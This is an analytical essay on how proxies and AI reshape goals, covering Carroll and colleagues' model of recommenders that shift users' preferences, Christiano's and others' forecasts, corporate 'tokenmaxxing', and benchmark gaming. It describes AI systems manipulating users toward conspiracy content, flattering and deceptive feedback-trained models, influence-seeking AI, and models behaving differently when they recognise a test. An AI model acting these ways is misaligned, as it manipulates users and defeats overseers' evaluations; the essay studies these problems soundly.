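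Whether this is harmful depends on how much the omitted features matter. Neth's condition, which he calls Actual Balance, holds if some omitted feature is now above its minimum and letting it fall to the minimum would leave things worse than they are today, whatever the gains elsewhere. The school meets this condition under its original standard because it started at 4.47 and can reach at most 3.16 without any writing. Where the condition holds, pushing the proxy to its limit does harm, and Neth concludes that Nguyen was largely right. But the result describes only the long run and doesn't show how soon the harm arrives, so a proxy may be fine if nobody optimises it too hard.

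Neth's model keeps true utility fixed, so it can explain the harm of value capture only if people's real good stays the same while their opinions change. If the school's standard shifts until writing has no weight, Actual Balance no longer holds, and a timetable with no writing counts as the best one in the model. The remedy Neth finds most plausible, which is to maximise a proxy until things start to get worse and then stop and look for a better one, has the same weakness. As he admits, it can be hard to know whether things are getting worse, and it is harder still if the proxy has changed people's idea of what "worse" means.

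Nguyen's emphasis on experience helps here. Someone who has come to care only about steps can still notice that their knees hurt, and a researcher who cares only about citations can still be bored. These signs do not depend entirely on what people currently think they value. They are less useful to a school, where pupils who miss out on writing may not find out for years.

### AI systems that change their users

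Unlike a printed ranking, an AI system that learns from its users can adapt its behavior to each of them, which may change what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine what happens if developers ignore this influence. Standard training methods represent a person's preferences with a single reward function, a rule that gives each action a score. Carroll and colleagues let this function vary with the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let the system's actions change that state.

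In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a man called Bob does not want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Suppose the system is scored at each step according to what Bob wants at that moment. The first conspiracy video scores −100, because he still objects to it, but each later one scores +100. The system breaks even after two videos and is ahead from the third, so if training rewards the total over three or more steps, the best strategy is to convert Bob. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever earns the highest total. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this structure.

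Although Carroll and colleagues do not use Winner's term, Bob's case is closer to reverse adaptation than to ordinary reward hacking. Each score correctly records what Bob wants at the time, so the problem shows up only when his current preferences are compared with his earlier ones.

Having the system stick to Bob's first preferences also causes problems. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one and pull him back if he began to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user, Charlie, while he approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking, and goes on encouraging them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry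 and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

Judging everything by the person's final preferences is riskier still, because it ignores their earlier objections. The system would have an incentive to convert Bob even if it had only one step to do it. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

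Developers could instead make a system consider only the immediate result of each action, so that it gains nothing from changing a user slowly. But such a system would still choose clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust only later. Developers could also judge the system by the preferences people would have developed without it. But that would mean giving up on helping people improve on those preferences, which may be the main purpose of a tutor or a therapist.

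Carroll and colleagues' most cautious rule allows a system to act only if every version of the person it might bring about would be at least as satisfied as if the system had done nothing. In Bob's case, the rule prevents the system from acting at all. They compare eight such rules and conclude that each either permits harmful influence or is too cautious to be practical. They remain fairly hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

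The researchers built these tiny examples by hand, and they prove that each rule can fail but not that it often does. Carroll and colleagues cite clickbait and flattering chatbots as signs of real influence. Neth cites recent experiments in which models trained on human feedback became flattering and deceptive because users liked it. But flattery can succeed by exploiting a taste that people already have, which makes it closer to reward hacking. To show that a system had changed what its users want, researchers would need to measure users' preferences before and after they used it and compare any change with that in people who did not use it.

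Philosophers also disagree about whether such a change would be wrong in itself. *Inauthentic Value Shifts* argues that designers of AI systems should guard against changes that alienate people from their identity, especially outside the West, because large language models tend to reflect American values. Aboodi (2025) replies that such changes are a problem only if manipulation causes them, and that the worry about authenticity is peculiarly Western. If Aboodi is right, what happened to John and Shelley was probably not wrong, since they bought their Fitbits freely and could have taken them off before the opera.

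## Are institutions changing their goals to suit AI?

So far, there is better evidence that AI is changing what institutions do and measure than that it is changing their goals. Staff can game a measure while their employer keeps its old goal, and scientists can move to new topics without revising their idea of good research. Several writers expect AI to cause something like reverse adaptation, and their predictions can now be compared with cases from science, software companies and the oversight of AI.

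### Two forecasts

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that machine learning will help people most with goals that are easy to measure. A campaign that wants people's votes can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping voters decide whether a candidate would bring about the kind of society they want is much harder, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. Trial and error is not enough, so the helper has to understand the question. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime. Institutions already lean towards the measurable goal in each pair, and he expects machine learning to make this worse because it can search an enormous range of strategies for those that improve a metric.

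He thinks people will at first notice the failures and improve the proxies. But as society becomes more complicated, they will need automated trial and error to improve the proxies too, and that process will also pursue something measurable. Police forces might create a false sense of security and suppress complaints. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while.

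Most of Christiano's story describes Goodhart's law on the scale of a whole society. Its citizens still want less crime but have lost the power to get it. He comes closer to reverse adaptation when he imagines legislation that succeeds by undermining people's ability to perceive problems, because they could then no longer compare what they have with what they wanted.

Christiano also suggests how an organisation can pursue growth if nobody in it has chosen growth as the goal, a question Winner leaves open. Some companies, officials and AI systems will happen to seek influence. Those that do will tend to gain it, so they can come to dominate unless competitors or regulators hold them back. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking AI systems.

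*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but perhaps more because these institutions need people. A state needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so it has reasons to educate them and keep them fairly content. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can ignore them more. If AI did most of the work and paid most of the taxes, other governments could also ignore their citizens more, even if every AI system did exactly what its operators asked.

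Winner draws nearly the opposite conclusion from an organisation's dependence on its customers. He thinks this dependence gives the organisation a motive to manage what they want. Both conclusions can be true of the same company. If it no longer needed human customers, it would have no reason to advertise to them. That would end one kind of reverse adaptation, but it would probably leave those people worse off.

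Kulveit and colleagues forecast some changes in what people want. They expect writers and artists to cater increasingly to AI systems, as many already cater to recommendation algorithms. They also expect people to stop learning skills that AI seems likely to take over, which makes AI more likely to take them over. But their argument relies mostly on competition. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that do not, whatever their managers believe.

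These arguments are about the future. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside a gradual loss of human power. The forecasts are also hard to check because, as Kulveit and colleagues admit, many institutions have no external reference point for measuring how well they serve people.

### Winner's term applied to chatbots

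Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, is one of the few writers to apply Winner's term to AI. Hila quotes Winner's definition and pairs it with the philosopher Andy Clark's related idea of surroundings that exploit people's habits for somebody else's purposes. Companies that sell chatbots have a reason to maximise use as a proxy for profit, and a confident or flattering answer may increase use as much as a correct one. Users did not design the system, and they adapt to what it offers.

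Most of the paper is a model of how people decide whether to check an AI system's output. Users range from those who accept a conclusion only after working through the reasons themselves to those who accept nearly everything. Hila treats the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by delegating, regardless of what others do, although everyone would be better off if they all checked.

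The benefit of delegating is *P*/*C* + *rn*, where *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they take, *n* is the number of people who delegate, and *r* is what each user gains from every other person doing the same. Beyond a certain number of users, *P* falls because errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them. In an invented example, *C* is 2 and *r* is 0.05. If 10 people delegate and quality is 8, each gets a benefit of 4.5. If 60 people delegate and quality drops to 6, each gets a benefit of 6, so delegating becomes more attractive even though the work is a quarter worse.

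Hila calls the result "delegation lock-in". Careful users start accepting answers unchecked because they cannot otherwise keep up with others. They may still think that checking is right, in which case only their behaviour has changed, not their goal, as with the law school administrators who chased a ranking they did not believe in. Reverse adaptation would come later, if they or their successors forgot what checking was for.

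Lock-in is not inevitable in the model. A stubborn minority may keep checking, or institutions may require people to disclose AI use and show their sources. Hila considers all these outcomes plausible but derives them from assumptions about users, not data on their behavior.

### Where the data are

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* accepted, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analyse 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. To find the papers that used AI, they trained a language model called BERT to recognise them by title and abstract, using papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. To test BERT, they compared its results with expert labels for 1,320 papers, each labelled by three experts. It scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalises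 both missed papers and false alarms. BERT identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it could expect to lead a project 1.37 years sooner. But the AI papers as a group covered a narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues mapped every paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and found that batches of AI papers spread out 4.63% less than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests fewer of them were building on each other's work.

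Both figures compare AI papers with other papers. A reader of the abstract could easily conclude, wrongly, that science has covered 4.63% fewer topics since AI arrived.

Hao and colleagues also looked at why AI is used more on some topics than others. The amount of available data mattered, while funding priorities and a topic's earlier impact hardly did. They compare this to working under a lamp post, where the light is good, and worry that scientists will neglect questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for which data are often scarce.

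This could be a mild form of reverse adaptation, in which scientists still want to understand nature but choose their questions to suit the tool, though it doesn't obviously involve gaming a measure. It would resemble Winner's example of people who want to get around and end up wanting a car. But the same pattern would appear if no scientist had changed topic and fields with plenty of data had adopted AI first. Hao and colleagues found that the career advantages remained when they compared scientists who had started out in similar positions. This does not show that AI changed anyone's choice of question, and they say they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

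The study also mostly covers older technology. Support vector machines and principal component analysis, which long predate chatbots, are among the most common methods it covers, and its analysis of generative AI is preliminary. BERT also could not detect AI use that papers didn't mention in their titles or abstracts.

Following the same scientists before and after they took up AI would give better evidence, because it would show which questions they dropped. Even then, a scientist might drop a question as hopeless but still want it answered. The goal would have changed if funders and hiring committees came to believe that questions without much data were not worth asking.

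### Rewarding employees for using AI

Several technology companies went further and made AI use a goal. AI companies measure use in tokens, small pieces of text that average about three quarters of a word. In the spring of 2026, executives were promoting heavy token use as the sign of a good employee, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026). The practice became known as tokenmaxxing. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes the chips that process tokens, said something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 was not using $250,000 worth of tokens.

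Meta announced in late 2025 that it would judge staff on "AI-driven impact", which in practice meant how much they used chatbots and agents, according to *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account based on reporting by WIRED and others. An internal leaderboard gave employees titles such as "Token Legend" until the company shut it down in April 2026 after a leak. In June, about 6,000 employees received a memo warning that internal AI costs were running into billions of dollars. About two dozen people whom Meta had laid off sued in July, alleging that staff on sick or family leave were disadvantaged because they could not accumulate any AI use. Meta denies this.

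In a September memo, Meta told its engineers that it would not judge their impact by token counts. It called this a clarification, saying it had always judged people by their contributions. Long Yue (2026) of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, relaying a report by The Information, adds that AI agents were by then assisting with 93% of Meta's code changes, and that the executives behind the memo described AI adoption as a means to better and faster work. But Meta was also encouraging staff to try Hatch, an agent that uses far more tokens than its earlier tools. In *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*, Pearl (2026) suggests that this contradicts telling staff to use fewer tokens.

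Amazon had similar trouble with an unofficial leaderboard called Kirorank. Employees were reportedly running agents on meaningless tasks to climb it, and Amazon removed it in May (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). By June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were limiting how much AI their staff could use, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026).

The employees with the meaningless tasks were gaming a count. They presumably knew the tasks were meaningless, so their idea of useful work had not changed, which makes this an ordinary case of Goodhart's law.

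The companies' aims are harder to establish. Amazon gave its reasons in a memo to its engineers, published in October as *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). Terkowitz, a senior engineer, wrote that long-term results are the best measure of work but arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends, so Amazon had sometimes counted tokens, tool adoption or code changes instead. He called these measures "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters. Amazon's ability to explain this clearly shows that it still has its original standard of long-term results.

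Yet the memo treats AI as more than one tool among many. Terkowitz was certain that AI would be at the centre of software engineering, whatever the best practices turned out to be. In the memo, an engineer whose work does not benefit from current AI tools has made "a finding, not a failing", but should document the reasons, tell a manager and work on solutions. Engineers who do use AI don't have to justify it in the same way, although managers are supposed to check whether the heaviest users produce correspondingly more. Amazon still judges the work by its results but presumes that good work will involve AI, which is the closest the episode comes to reverse adaptation. The presumption may be right, and Amazon also has a commercial reason to make it because it sells AI services.

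The retreat from token counts shows that the companies could still recognise a bad measure less than a year after adopting it. Large monthly bills helped them do so, and the leaderboards might have lasted much longer if tokens had been cheap. The profit motive explains the cuts in waste better than Winner's theory does. But the companies kept the AI tools, and Meta would now find it difficult to give them up because AI is involved in 93% of its code changes.

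Terkowitz also wrote that the flawed measures still correlate well with the outputs that matter, which can be true even if the gains in those outputs are small. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Heavy users of AI could therefore release more software than light users, consistent with Terkowitz's correlation, while a manager who counted code changes would greatly overestimate the benefit. A 30% rise in releases is still a real gain if the software is good. The study does not show that any company had started to value code for its own sake.

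### Tests that models learn to pass

Regulators could make the same mistake about safety. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Gasser and colleagues argue that AI oversight relies too heavily on benchmarks, or standard sets of tests. Because developers compete on the scores, they and their models adapt to the tests, and a model can score higher without becoming safer or more useful. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran during them.

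Gasser and colleagues think AI makes the problem worse because no human has to work out how to beat the test. They go too far when they write that models learn from an evaluation while it is under way, since a model's internal settings normally stay fixed during a test. The adaptation mostly happens later, when developers train the next version. But they are right that a model can behave differently if it recognises a test, and they cite evidence that leading models sometimes do.

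Test questions can also get into the training material by accident, which makes the test a worse measure without anyone gaming it. OpenAI disclosed that this had happened with several standard benchmarks for GPT-4. Some of the improvement in scores was then real and some came from earlier exposure to the questions, and outsiders could not easily tell how much came from each.

None of these examples shows a regulator changing its goal. The American officials who caught Volkswagen in 2015 still wanted cleaner air, and could see that passing the test did not guarantee it. Reverse adaptation would occur if regulators came to regard a model as safe because it had passed its tests, and lost interest in harms that no benchmark covers. Gasser and colleagues see a risk of this in single overall scores, because an improvement in one respect can hide a decline in another. They similarly argue that the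 risk categories in the European Union's AI Act make the law workable but should not be mistaken for a complete account of the risks.

One proposal is to use several measures that check one another, and to review regularly whether each still tracks what it was meant to. On a social media platform, for instance, engineers, independent researchers and affected users would meet to ask who was being harmed instead of whether engagement was up. Every major evaluation would also expire on a set date unless someone showed that it still worked.

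Several measures can all miss the same thing, so the expiry date is probably more useful. It would require regulators to keep asking what a test was for, and to answer they would need evidence from outside the test, especially about what AI systems do in use. Oversight is currently weakest at that stage. In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that pre-release testing had become increasingly sophisticated, while post-release monitoring remained underdeveloped.
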